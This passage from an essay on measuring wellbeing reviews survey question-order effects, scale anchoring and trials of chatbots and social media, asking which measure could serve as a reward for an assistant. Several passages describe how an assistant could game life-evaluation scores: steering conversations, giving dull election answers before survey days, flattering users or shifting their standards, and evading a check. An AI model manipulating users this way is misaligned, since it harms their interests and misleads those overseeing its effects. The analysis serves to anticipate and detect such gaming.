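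Schimmack and Oishi's figures give a rough size for this effect. If a person's satisfaction with her friendships is one standard deviation above average, her expected life satisfaction is 0.32 standard deviations above average with a correlation of 0.32, and 0.40 with a correlation of 0.40. A well-chosen reminder would therefore add 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.16 points on a ladder with a standard deviation of 2. If every user had an area of life going that well and the assistant always mentioned it, the average would rise by 0.16 points. With the original marriage figures, it would rise by 0.7 points.

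A company could, within a week, run an experiment that randomly assigned users to talk about the best part of their lives, the worst part or something neutral before they rated their lives. Survey researchers have had no reason to run this experiment, because they ask everyone the same questions.

### When political questions came first

The strongest surviving case of a question-order effect came about by accident. In January 2008 Gallup began interviewing 1,000 American adults a day. Because it was an election year, the interviews opened with questions about politics, followed by the ladder. The political questions were fairly bland. Gallup later said they covered matters such as which party people identified with and how likely they were to vote.

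According to Deaton, the largest change in ladder scores in three years came on 6 April 2009, when the average rose by as much as one would expect if the country's income per person had more than doubled. The main events that day were an earthquake in Italy and the presentation of the US defence budget, but Gallup also inserted a new question between the political questions and the ladder that day.

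Gallup had already begun an experiment to find the cause. From 6 January to 5 April 2009, it asked a random half of each day's sample no political questions. People who answered political questions before rating their lives placed themselves about 0.6 of a step (about 0.3 standard deviations) lower than those who weren't asked any. The experiment covered about 90,000 interviews, so small samples can't explain the result. Deaton compares this difference with the gap between unemployed people and people in full-time work. That gap was 0.8 of a step, so three-quarters of the population would have had to lose their jobs to lower the average by the same amount.

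The remedy was a new question that asked whether people were satisfied with their personal life today, and the gap shrank to less than 0.1. The World Happiness Report (2013) puts the reduction at over 80%, and suggests opening with neutral factual questions instead of topics such as income, employment or social contact. People also discuss these topics with assistants. When Gallup later dropped a question about the direction of the country and kept only one about approval of the president, Deaton could no longer find a difference between the two halves of the sample.

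About 16 questions after the ladder, most of them on health, Gallup asked people whether they were satisfied with their standard of living. Without the new question, those who had started with politics were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say yes. Their reports of happiness, enjoyment and smiling the day before did not differ significantly from other people's, but reports of stress were 1.7 points more common and reports of anger and worry 0.6 points. This suggests that asking about politics first shifts reports of a specified day's feelings less than it shifts judgements of life, although the emotion questions also came later, when the effect may have been fading.

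#### Why politics lowered the scores

Deaton's explanation is that Americans disliked politics and politicians so much that thinking about them made their own lives look worse. Only 25% approved of Congress at the time. Gallup similarly wrote that the questions put people in a more negative frame of mind.

A bad mood is unlikely to account for the whole effect. If one point of mood moves the ladder by 0.1 to 0.15 points, the political questions would have had to lower people's moods by 4 to 6 points to lower the ladder by 0.6. Asking people how likely they are to vote is unlikely to do that. Gallup's corrections also fit poorly with a general bad mood. When its analysts estimated what people would have answered in 2008 without the political questions, the average rating of present life rose from 6.5 to 6.8, but the average rating of expected future life stayed the same.

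Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that the question about the country's direction lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of that direction, so the effect depends on a person's answer and not merely on the mention of politics. The political questions also affected groups differently, tilting the comparison between age groups in favour of the elderly. Perhaps people who have just said that the country is going wrong count this as part of how their own lives are going. They may also carry a critical standard over from one judgement to the next, or continue in the same tone. Lucas accepts that the effect is real and moderate in size, but regards its mechanism as undetermined.

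A company can take precautions without knowing the mechanism. An interviewer with no interest in the ladder score lowered it by 0.6 points with a few routine questions, so an order effect of that size is possible. But nobody has shown that a few pleasant questions can raise the score by as much, and an assistant might gain more by avoiding certain subjects. For example, if users often complete the survey on Fridays, an assistant could learn to give short, dull answers about the election on Thursday evenings and Fridays, leaving users who wanted to understand the candidates worse informed.

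### What the steps stand for

Someone answering the ladder question also has to decide what the top and bottom mean. One simple way to represent this is

score = 10 × (*L* − *W*) ÷ (*B* − *W*)

where *L* is how good the person takes her life to be, *W* is the worst life she has in mind and *B* is the best. Suppose that for the nurse *L* is 70, *W* is 0 and *B* is 100, in invented units, so she chooses 7. If she comes to think of a more modest life as the best possible one, so that *B* falls to 90, her score rises to 7.8. If she keeps her old idea of the best life but hears about lives much worse than any she had considered, so that *W* falls to −20, it rises to 7.5. If both change, it reaches 8.2, although her life is the same as before. People surely don't calculate like this, but the formula shows why a scale that respondents anchor for themselves can move at both ends.

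The picture of a ladder may also influence what people put at those ends. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words that 1,581 British adults gave when interpreting the question, and reported their main finding in the paper's title, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*. They did the study because earlier research had found that ladder scores reflect people's relative position in the income distribution and are sensitive to comparisons with others. Money and power do affect how lives go, so these thoughts are relevant. But if the nurse is thinking about rank when she answers, her score will depend partly on whom she compares herself with. An assistant that explains investment funds to her might lower her score by making her think of people with money to invest.

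Some participants interviewed for *Measuring positive mental health and flourishing in Denmark* noticed this dependence themselves. They said that their answer to a question about satisfaction would depend heavily on the context they gave it, and that comparing themselves with a homeless person or a child in Africa was different from comparing themselves with a next-door neighbour. The tenant whose assistant taught her to think of homeless people moved from the second kind of comparison to the first.

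A good experience can also lower a rating by raising the standard of comparison. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on how feelings enter judgements, describes an experiment in which people filled in a questionnaire in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but their own housing lower. The room presumably improved their mood but also raised the standard by which they judged their housing. The experiment comes from the same early research as the weather study, so the size of the effect is doubtful. If the pattern is right, an assistant could raise one wellbeing score and lower another in a single conversation, and a company that tracked only the first would miss the drop in the second.

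Some standards of comparison may last for decades. Schwarz and Strack cite research on Americans who grew up during the Great Depression. Those who had suffered more hardship as adolescents were more likely to report high wellbeing in old age. Schwarz and Strack interpret this as a sign that hardship set a baseline that made everything later look like an improvement. The data are correlational, so other explanations are possible. For example, hardship might have taught some people to cope, or those it harmed most might have died before anyone interviewed them.

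#### Patients whose standards change

The best evidence that scale meanings change over weeks and months comes from medicine. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed a model of how this happens, which many health researchers still use. In the model, a change in health leads the patient to compare herself with other people, seek support, reorder her goals or revise her expectations. These responses can change her internal standards (scale recalibration), her values, and her idea of what quality of life includes. Some of these responses happen through conversation, so an assistant could prompt them in a user whose health hasn't changed.

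Some questionnaires seem less affected than others by changes in people's standards. *Does response shift impact interpretation of change* compared several health measures in people who had been through major life events. Scales that covered a single aspect of health and were built with item response theory (a statistical method for selecting and scoring questions) showed no effect of those events on how answers should be interpreted. Scales that covered several aspects or were built by older methods were more sensitive to the events. The events also changed what people considered when they answered. After a change in their work, for example, people focused more on relationships and less on keeping up their usual roles.

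Breadth and method of construction varied together, so the comparison can't show which of them protected the narrow scales. If breadth matters, life evaluations are poorly protected, because no question is broader than one about life as a whole. For example, the nurse can revise what she means by "the best possible life" much more freely than what she means by "climbing a flight of stairs".

### Weeks of conversation

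Experiments on mood and question order have mostly used one brief cue, such as a written memory or a few questions about politics. The researchers gave everyone in a condition the same cue and had no reason to prefer high answers. An assistant may talk with a user every day for a month before she next answers the ladder question, choose topics to suit her, and have learned from earlier users what raises the score. Any estimate from this research of how much such an assistant could change a life evaluation may therefore be too high or too low.

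The two sides of the dispute largely agree that what is often on a person's mind affects how she judges her life, which makes long use of an assistant more worrying than a single question. Schwarz and Strack hold that information comes to mind more easily if a person has used it recently or uses it often. A preceding question affects only how recently she used it. Schimmack and Oishi think such questions matter little because people judge their lives by what is regularly on their minds. If so, changing what is regularly on a person's mind would change her answer. An assistant could gradually do that by bringing the conversation back to the nurse's friendships every evening and moving on quickly when she mentions the ward.

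Gallup's remedy would not work against a change of this kind. Asking people whether they are satisfied with their personal life turns their attention from politics back to their usual thoughts about themselves. But if the assistant has changed those thoughts, the question brings back the changed ones. Having separate software collect the ratings on a random day prevents an assistant from exploiting passing moods and recent topics, but it does nothing about a new idea of the best possible life, which would affect the user's rating on any day and in any software.

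Even a small shift would be enough. In the invented comparison between helping the nurse with her conflict and praising her, praise matched real help on the ladder once a change in how she used the scale raised her score by 0.23 points. Routine political questions changed the score by more than twice that much, though they lowered it, and only temporarily.

Several things should limit how much an assistant can influence the nurse's life evaluations. She also hears from her friends, her manager and her bank, and Schwarz and Strack expect any one reminder to have less effect when there are others. She may notice that the assistant is always positive and discount what it tells her, as the participants in 1983 discounted their moods once they knew the cause. The stability of life evaluations over years also suggests that people's standards don't change with every new influence, though the respondents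 in those studies weren't talking each evening to a system that gained from changing their standards.

To check whether users' standards have changed, a company could give them the same short description of another person's life every few months and ask where that person stands on the ladder. If users begin to place the person higher and a randomly chosen comparison group without the assistant does not, the assistant has probably changed what the steps mean to its users. The check would miss some changes, since the nurse might become easier to please about her own life while judging everyone else's as strictly as before. The assistant must also never see the descriptions, or it could learn to persuade users not to judge those lives by the standards it had taught them to apply to their own.

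## What trials of chatbots and social media have moved, and for how long

Since 2025, several research groups have tested how chatbots affect their users' answers, which experiments with film clips and survey questions can only suggest. The groups assigned people to different chatbots, or to different conversations with the same one, and asked them how they were, in some cases weeks later. None of the groups trained a chatbot to raise the answers, so the results show how far answers move when a chatbot isn't rewarded for moving them.

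### One conversation and its follow-up

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most widely used. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about a hobby or interest. Participants answered the same wellbeing questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

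At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when the problem was very serious or the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

Wellbeing barely changed. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower, relative to their own starting point, than people who had discussed a hobby (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up they scored about 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

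The paper describes the first result both as personal advice temporarily reducing wellbeing and as the hobby chat temporarily raising it. The difference between the groups fits either description. A third group that answered the questionnaires without talking to a chatbot would have helped to decide between them, because people often report fewer bad feelings the second time a researcher asks.

Even at the favourable end of the follow-up's interval, the average benefit of the advice over a hobby chat was only 0.04 standard deviations. In the invented example, helping the nurse with her ward manager raised her ladder score by 0.38 points, or 0.19 standard deviations, which is nearly five times as much. A few participants may have gained that much while most gained nothing, and the hobby chat may also have done some good. But a single typical piece of advice probably changes the average score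 very little.

#### One score from ten questionnaires

These results can't show whether feelings or judgements changed, because the score combines about ten questionnaires (the paper's two lists differ over a sleep scale). One is an affect grid, on which people mark how pleasant and how energetic they feel at that moment. On another, the PANAS, they rate a list of positive and negative feelings. A third is the set of wellbeing questions from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which includes one about satisfaction with life. Others cover depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, social life and feelings about work.

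Luettgau and colleagues reduced 90 questions to a single factor, a score that captures as much as possible of what the answers have in common. It explained 27% of the variation. People's scores correlated at 0.89 or more from one occasion to the next, so the factor mostly reflects lasting differences between people. In this score, a clear rise in momentary mood with no change in life satisfaction could look the same as a slight rise in everything.

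The paper gives separate results only for the short depression and anxiety screens. In each condition, about 6–8% of people moved into the clinical range or became reliably worse, and the conditions did not differ.

One of the ONS questions is about how happy people felt yesterday, and the depression and anxiety screens cover the last two weeks. A 20-minute chat can't change how happy people were yesterday, and it makes up a tiny part of two weeks. If the two groups' answers to these questions diverged straight after the chat, the cause must have been mood, memory or a different use of the scale. The researchers could use the data they already have to compare this shift across the 90 questions and see which kinds an ordinary chatbot moves most.

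#### Did the advice help?

By the follow-up, people who followed the advice had improved by 0.11 more than people who did not. The corresponding difference in the hobby group was 0.17, so a company could not take the 0.11 as proof that its advice works. Motivated people may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest a demand effect, in which some participants reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected both.

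Asking users directly has the same weakness. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was just as large for advice about hobbies as for advice about careers, health and relationships.

Giving the chatbot personal details, such as a participant's age and questionnaire answers, made scores at the follow-up slightly higher (by 0.05) than those of people whose chatbot lacked these details, but still no higher than the hobby group's.

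#### Better than what?

Another study, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner and colleagues, 2025), compared 334 people who discussed randomly assigned topics with a chatbot and 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot group reported greater happiness afterwards, particularly when the topic was negative, such as guilt or depression.

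This need not contradict the UK trial. The same conversation could leave people in a better mood than writing alone about guilt would, but in a worse mood than chatting about a hobby would. A company that reports a rise in users' mood should therefore say what users would otherwise have been doing.

To explain the gain, Heffner and colleagues looked at how emotional tone changed during the conversations. In negative conversations, participants' own messages gradually became more positive, in line with the chatbot's. The researchers also used a computational model to track "sentiment prediction errors", the differences between the tone people expected and the tone that occurred, and found that the history of these errors predicted how happy people were at the end. If pleasant surprises produce the gain, regular users should get less of it as they learn what to expect.

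### A month of daily chats

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal activity, that made Llama-3.1-70B act as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The model became warmer and more humorous, claimed to have experiences of its own and showed more interest in the user. They added or subtracted the vector at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

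In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or government policy. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

#### Ratings of the chatbot

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful.

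Attachment changed differently over time. People who used a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show this pattern.

Enthusiasm does not always fade this quickly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to it with each session and rated it more competent and useful, whether or not it had information about them. Five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

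None of these ratings measures the user's wellbeing. A person can find a chatbot engaging, useful or hard to give up without being any better off. In the five-day trial, for example, people whose chatbot had personal information ended no more confident in their ability to cope than the others.

#### Ratings of the self

Kirk and colleagues had participants assigned to emotional topics mark their mood on an affect grid immediately before and after each chat. The warm versions left people feeling about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than the cold versions did, after adjusting for their mood before the chat.

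That advantage faded as well. Mood after chats fell by 0.12 points a session with the warm versions and by 0.04 with the cold versions, though the decline for the cold versions was too small to distinguish from zero. At those rates, the warm versions' advantage would shrink from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth, as one would expect if people stop being pleasantly surprised. If the average lift of 2.5 points lasted only as long as a ten-minute chat, it would add less than 0.03 points to a person's average mood for the day.

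Participants also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined these into two scores, for emotional and social health. Participants using the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but a small average benefit from warmth.

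None of these questionnaires asks for a judgement of life as a whole, so the trial did not measure life evaluations. The general wellbeing scale, for instance, asks about feelings over the last two weeks. The trial does show that feelings in the moment can rise while feelings and social ties over a longer period stay flat.

The topic mattered more than the warmth. After four weeks, people who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, although they had at first found their conversations more engaging. Policy debaters were also 0.09 standard deviations better off than people who had talked to a chatbot only once, while those who discussed personal matters were about level with that group. The comparison with people who talked only once is weaker evidence, because participants were not randomly assigned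 between the studies. The researchers suggest that emotional chats took the place of something more beneficial.

#### Loneliness and hours of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes a four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial's four main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could talk about anything.

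Loneliness and socialising both fell a little across the whole trial. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. They also found that people who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't show whether spending hours a day with a chatbot instead of friends makes people lonelier, or whether lonely people talk to it more.

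### Feeling better while thinking less of one's friends

An assistant can also improve a user's mood while lowering her opinion of part of her life. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 US adults. In three of the four groups, each person had 12 conversations with a chatbot, which agreed with users in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. The fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

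People felt better after talking to the agreeing chatbot than after either of the others. Over the three weeks, however, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the groups did not differ in general emotional wellbeing.

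One explanation is that the agreeing chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. With the agreeing chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The pleasant room in the earlier experiment may have raised people's standard for housing in the same way.

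The fall could also be real, because the agreeing chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and acting on it could have made friendships worse. Ibrahim and colleagues found, with 1,099 other people, that one conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. That makes resentment a less likely cause, but it doesn't show what happened to friendships over three weeks. So we don't know whether users' social lives got worse or only their ratings did.

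The finding needs to be replicated, because satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, which the researchers had planned to collect but not to use as a main test. Because people without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, the comparison over the three weeks can't show whether the agreeing chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Still, a company that collected only mood ratings after chats would have judged the agreeing chatbot a success and missed a possible drop in satisfaction with social interactions.

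Users might not notice the downside either. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best rather than that its advice was the most useful.

### Giving up Facebook

One social media experiment allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of measure because it used both on the same people. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. During those weeks, participants answered brief text messages about how they were feeling, and at the end they answered survey questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety.

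Deactivation improved an index of the survey answers by about 0.09 standard deviations, and life satisfaction was among the components that rose. Text-message reports of momentary affect also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. Life evaluation therefore changed at least as clearly as momentary affect, whereas in the chatbot trials the measure that changed was mood after a chat.

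There are several possible reasons. Moods vary a lot from one message to the next, so the text messages may have missed a real effect. Participants also knew that they had given up Facebook, and someone who believes that quitting is healthy may rely on that belief when she judges her month. But participants also spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone, and a person might reasonably value the extra company without feeling happier when a message arrived.

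Allcott and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, which reported two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with deactivating for only the first week, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. The index did not include life satisfaction.

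These effects are small next to those of survey design. Gallup's opening questions about politics lowered ladder scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, more than three times the improvement from a month without Facebook. If a company changed its assistant and the questions preceding its wellbeing survey in the same month, the new questions could easily hide the assistant's effect on scores.

### Where measurements are missing

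The table shows what each trial found for users' reports about themselves, not their ratings of the chatbot. SD is standard deviation, and a plus sign means the group named first did better. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues has no entry because its results are more about advice, disclosure and attitudes to chatbots than wellbeing.

| Measure | Minutes after a chat | During or after weeks of treatment | Weeks after a single chat |
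|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | Kirk and colleagues: +2.5 points of 100, warm against cold, fading; Ibrahim and colleagues: higher, agreeing against neutral; Heffner and colleagues: higher, chatbot against journal | Allcott and colleagues (2020): no significant change, off Facebook against on | Empty |
| Day reconstruction | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Feelings over recent days or weeks | Empty | Kirk and colleagues: 0.00 SD, warm against cold; Allcott and colleagues (2025): +0.06 SD without Facebook, +0.04 SD without Instagram | Kirk and colleagues: no effect of warmth or topic |
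| Loneliness and social contact | Empty | Kirk and colleagues: +0.04 SD, not significant, warm against cold; Fang and colleagues: slightly lonelier, personal against open topics | Kirk and colleagues: no effect of warmth or topic |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Empty | Ibrahim and colleagues: −0.20 SD, agreeing against neutral | Empty |
| Life satisfaction or ladder | Empty | Allcott and colleagues (2020): higher without Facebook | Empty |
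| Several kinds combined | Luettgau and colleagues: −0.09, problem against hobby | Empty | Luettgau and colleagues: −0.02, problem against hobby |

None of these trials used day reconstruction, and none of the chatbot trials reports a separate effect on a life evaluation at any point, so they don't show that chatbots move mood more than life evaluations. They support the narrower claim that chatbots can move mood within minutes while broader reports of feelings stay about the same over weeks.

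The most useful addition would be a life satisfaction question or a ladder, asked straight after a chat and again a few weeks later, with its result reported separately. The first answer would show how far a conversation can move people's judgement of their lives before it has had time to change those lives, and the second would show how much of that movement remains. Luettgau and colleagues asked a suitable question at both times, but the answers can't be separated from the combined score.

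The trials also leave a gap between effects lasting minutes and effects lasting weeks, because they measured mood as a chat ended or at the start of the next one, but not in the hours between. How much a lift in mood adds to the daily average depends on how quickly it fades. Researchers could measure how quickly it fades by asking participants about their mood at a few random times over the rest of the day.

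## Which measure follows how people's lives go

A company choosing a reward would want a score that tracks how well users' lives are going, as long as nobody interferes with it. This is hard to test because wellbeing can't be measured directly. Researchers compare people's answers with facts that probably go with wellbeing, such as their income, employment, choices, lifespan and what their friends say about them.

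Each of these comparisons suits some theories of wellbeing better than others. Work and health appear on many objective lists, choices matter most to a desire theorist, and a friend's opinion of how someone's life is going resembles a life evaluation. A hedonist accepts none of these as a final test. If mood were unrelated to income, she could conclude that income matters less than people think. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* argues that no single conception of wellbeing is definitive, although its author earlier worked with Diener on a book that treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure.

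Noise also complicates the comparison. Kapteyn and colleagues noted in 2014 that researchers had paid relatively little attention to the reliability of experienced measures, meaning the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. A noisy measure correlates less strongly with everything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that health, measured without error, has a true correlation of 0.3 both with people's usual mood and with their considered view of their lives. If a ladder answer has a reliability of 0.6, it will correlate with health at 0.23. If one day of mood ratings has a reliability of 0.4 as a guide to usual mood, it will correlate with health at 0.19. The ladder would seem to track health better, although the true correlations are equal. Noise doesn't change the expected difference between the averages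 of two groups, though it makes the estimate of that difference less certain.

### Money

The best-known disagreement between the measures concerns income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to Gallup's daily survey of Americans. Each doubling of income went with roughly the same gain in ladder scores, but reports of yesterday's feelings improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Beyond that point, more money seemed to improve people's opinion of their lives but not how they felt day to day.

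In a 2021 paper, Matthew Killingsworth analyzed about 1.7 million experience-sampling reports from 33,391 employed American adults and found no such plateau. Their mood rose with the logarithm of income about as steeply above $80,000 as below it. His participants rated how they felt at the moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good, whereas Gallup's respondents answered yes or no.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data with Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported a plateau only among roughly the least happy fifth of people, whose mood improved little once income passed about $100,000. Everyone else's mood continued to rise with income. They attributed the earlier result to Gallup's questions. Most people say yes when asked whether they felt happy yesterday, so the answers mainly show who is unhappy and can't distinguish contented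 people from delighted ones.

The apparent difference between judging a life and feeling good therefore came largely from the answer options people were given. A company could make the same mistake if it compared a ladder with eleven steps to a mood question with two answers.

The ladder may also have an unfair advantage when measures are tested against income, because Nilsson and colleagues found that it makes people think about money and power. If people partly base their step on their salary, ladder scores will follow income even if the money does nothing else for them. Kahneman and Deaton found that income and education were more closely related to the ladder, while health, loneliness and caring for someone were relatively stronger predictors of daily feelings. Researchers will therefore tend to prefer the ladder if they test the measures against income, but may not if they test them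 against loneliness.

### Work and care

The measures differ more for unemployment. Dolan and colleagues compared ladder scores with ratings of up to three of the previous day's activities, both from the same Americans. Employed people placed themselves about three-quarters of a step higher on the ladder than unemployed people (0.37 standard deviations). But they reported being 0.08 points less happy during their activities on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The two groups also reported similar levels of negative feelings and found their activities about equally meaningful.

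Dolan and colleagues suggest that sampling only three activities from a day may have made their tests less sensitive. But the 95% interval for the difference in happiness already reflects the noise this adds. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to employed people, they were only about 0.06 points happier, or 0.04 standard deviations. The gap on the ladder was about nine times as large.

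A 2010 German study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, had already found this pattern with day reconstruction. According to *Informal caregiving, time use and experienced wellbeing* (Urwin, Lau and colleagues, 2022), the study separated two effects. Unemployed people enjoy the same activities less (the "saddening" effect), but they also spend their days differently, with less time in paid work, which people tend to rate poorly (the "time-composition" effect).

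Suppose a woman spends eight hours at work, which she rates 3 out of 6, and eight hours on other things, which she rates 5, so her average is 4. When she loses her job, she has sixteen hours for other things, but worry about money lowers her rating of them to 4. The time freed from work and the lower rating cancel out, so her average is still 4, although she may be desperate to work again.

Dolan and colleagues found that people who had been out of work for longer reported neither better nor worse wellbeing than those who had just lost their jobs, which does not support the idea that people get used to unemployment. A hedonist could say that the woman's days are no worse on balance, but a desire theorist would reply that she wants a job and lacks one, which is closer to what the ladder records.

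In the same data, the two measures also differ on which ethnic group seems to be doing worse. White respondents placed themselves slightly higher on the ladder than people from other ethnic groups. After the researchers adjusted for sex, marital status, employment and education, the ladder difference disappeared, and the other groups reported happier activities than white respondents did.

Such disagreements are possible because the two kinds of answer are only loosely related. People on the bottom step of the ladder averaged 3.0 for happiness during their activities, and people on the top step averaged 5.1. Yet the ladder accounted for only 9% of the variation in happiness, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. Each happiness rating covered a single activity, so a whole day's average would probably correlate more strongly with the ladder.

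#### Looking after a relative

Caring for a sick, disabled or elderly person at home seems at first to show the same pattern as unemployment. Urwin and colleagues used diaries in which British adults rated their enjoyment of each part of the day from 1 to 7. They reweighted the non-carers to match the carers on age, sex, long-term illness and other characteristics. Carers rated their lives 0.32 points lower than non-carers did on a seven-point scale, but enjoyed their days 0.07 points more.

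Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and only 206 carers contributed diaries. On a second satisfaction question, with answers from 0 to 10, carers scored just 0.10 points lower. They also reported being 0.46 points less happy the day before, though this too could be due to chance. The results therefore don't consistently show carers judging their lives worse but feeling better.

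The diary score includes ratings of sleep, which filled about 36% of the day. Carers rated sleep 0.10 points higher than non-carers did, which accounts for roughly half of their small advantage in the diary score. Among non-carers, enjoyment of the day correlated at only 0.03 with overall life satisfaction. The diaries covered only one or two days, but that is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because Dolan and colleagues found one ten times as large using single activities. A correlation so close to zero raises doubts about how people used the enjoyment scale, so this study is weak evidence for any of the measures.

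### Marriages, births and losses

Comparisons between people don't show whether unemployment makes people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people lose their jobs. Following the same people before and after an event partly solves this problem. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined such studies from 188 publications, with 65,911 participants, covering four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events. For most of the eight events, the effects on judgements of life were stronger and more consistent than the effects on feelings.

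The effect of unemployment on feelings is again disputed. Dolan and colleagues read this meta-analysis as evidence that losing a job does lasting harm to feelings as well, which contradicts their own results, but they note that the underlying studies varied widely. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites earlier research in which feelings recovered faster than life satisfaction after the death of a spouse or child.

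Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2019), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, compared life satisfaction and feelings in the same people over the same period. They used an Australian household survey that has interviewed a national sample every year since 2001, and estimated the effect of each major life event while holding other recorded events constant. They then calculated each event's total effect by multiplying the effect at each stage by the length of that stage in months and adding up the results, from two years before the event to four years after. In this total, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations for one year counts as much as a gain of 0.1 for three years.

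| Event | Life satisfaction | Feelings over the past four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, childbirth, retirement | Higher overall | No overall effect |
| Separation | Lower overall | Lower overall, but by less |
| Serious injury or illness, major financial loss | Lower overall | Lower overall |
| Moving home | Lower overall | No overall effect |

None of the events improved both measures overall. Feelings returned to their earlier level within two years of every positive event, but a major financial gain continued to raise life satisfaction. Being fired had little independent effect on either measure. The model held financial losses constant, so any harm that came through lost income would have counted as an effect of the financial loss.

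Some of the contrast may come from the questions and how people answered them. *The increasing cost of happiness*, which uses the same survey, lists the nine items in the measure of feelings, and four of them concern energy or tiredness, including whether people felt "worn out". New parents can be both delighted and exhausted, and these feelings would partly cancel out in the total score. People also told an interviewer how satisfied they were with life but reported their feelings on a form, so a wish to seem happily married might affect their answers about life satisfaction more than their answers about feelings.

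#### Judgements or longer periods?

A more general problem with the meta-analysis is that its measures of feelings and its measures of judgement covered different time frames. About 79% of the measures of feelings covered a specified period, such as the past week or month, and another 20% covered the present moment, while 91% of the measures of judgement specified no period. Life satisfaction might therefore respond more to a divorce either because it is a judgement or because it covers a longer period.

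The Australian comparison has the same weakness, because it compares feelings over four weeks with life satisfaction over no stated period. It is also weak evidence about experience sampling, which records feelings at single moments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people to report their feelings and judge their lives over matching periods, before and after an event.

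Age seems to be an exception to the general pattern. Buecker (2023), a meta-analysis of change across the lifespan, found that feelings change more with age, on average, than life satisfaction does. Someone who thinks ageing matters a great deal to how lives go could take this as a point in favour of asking about feelings.

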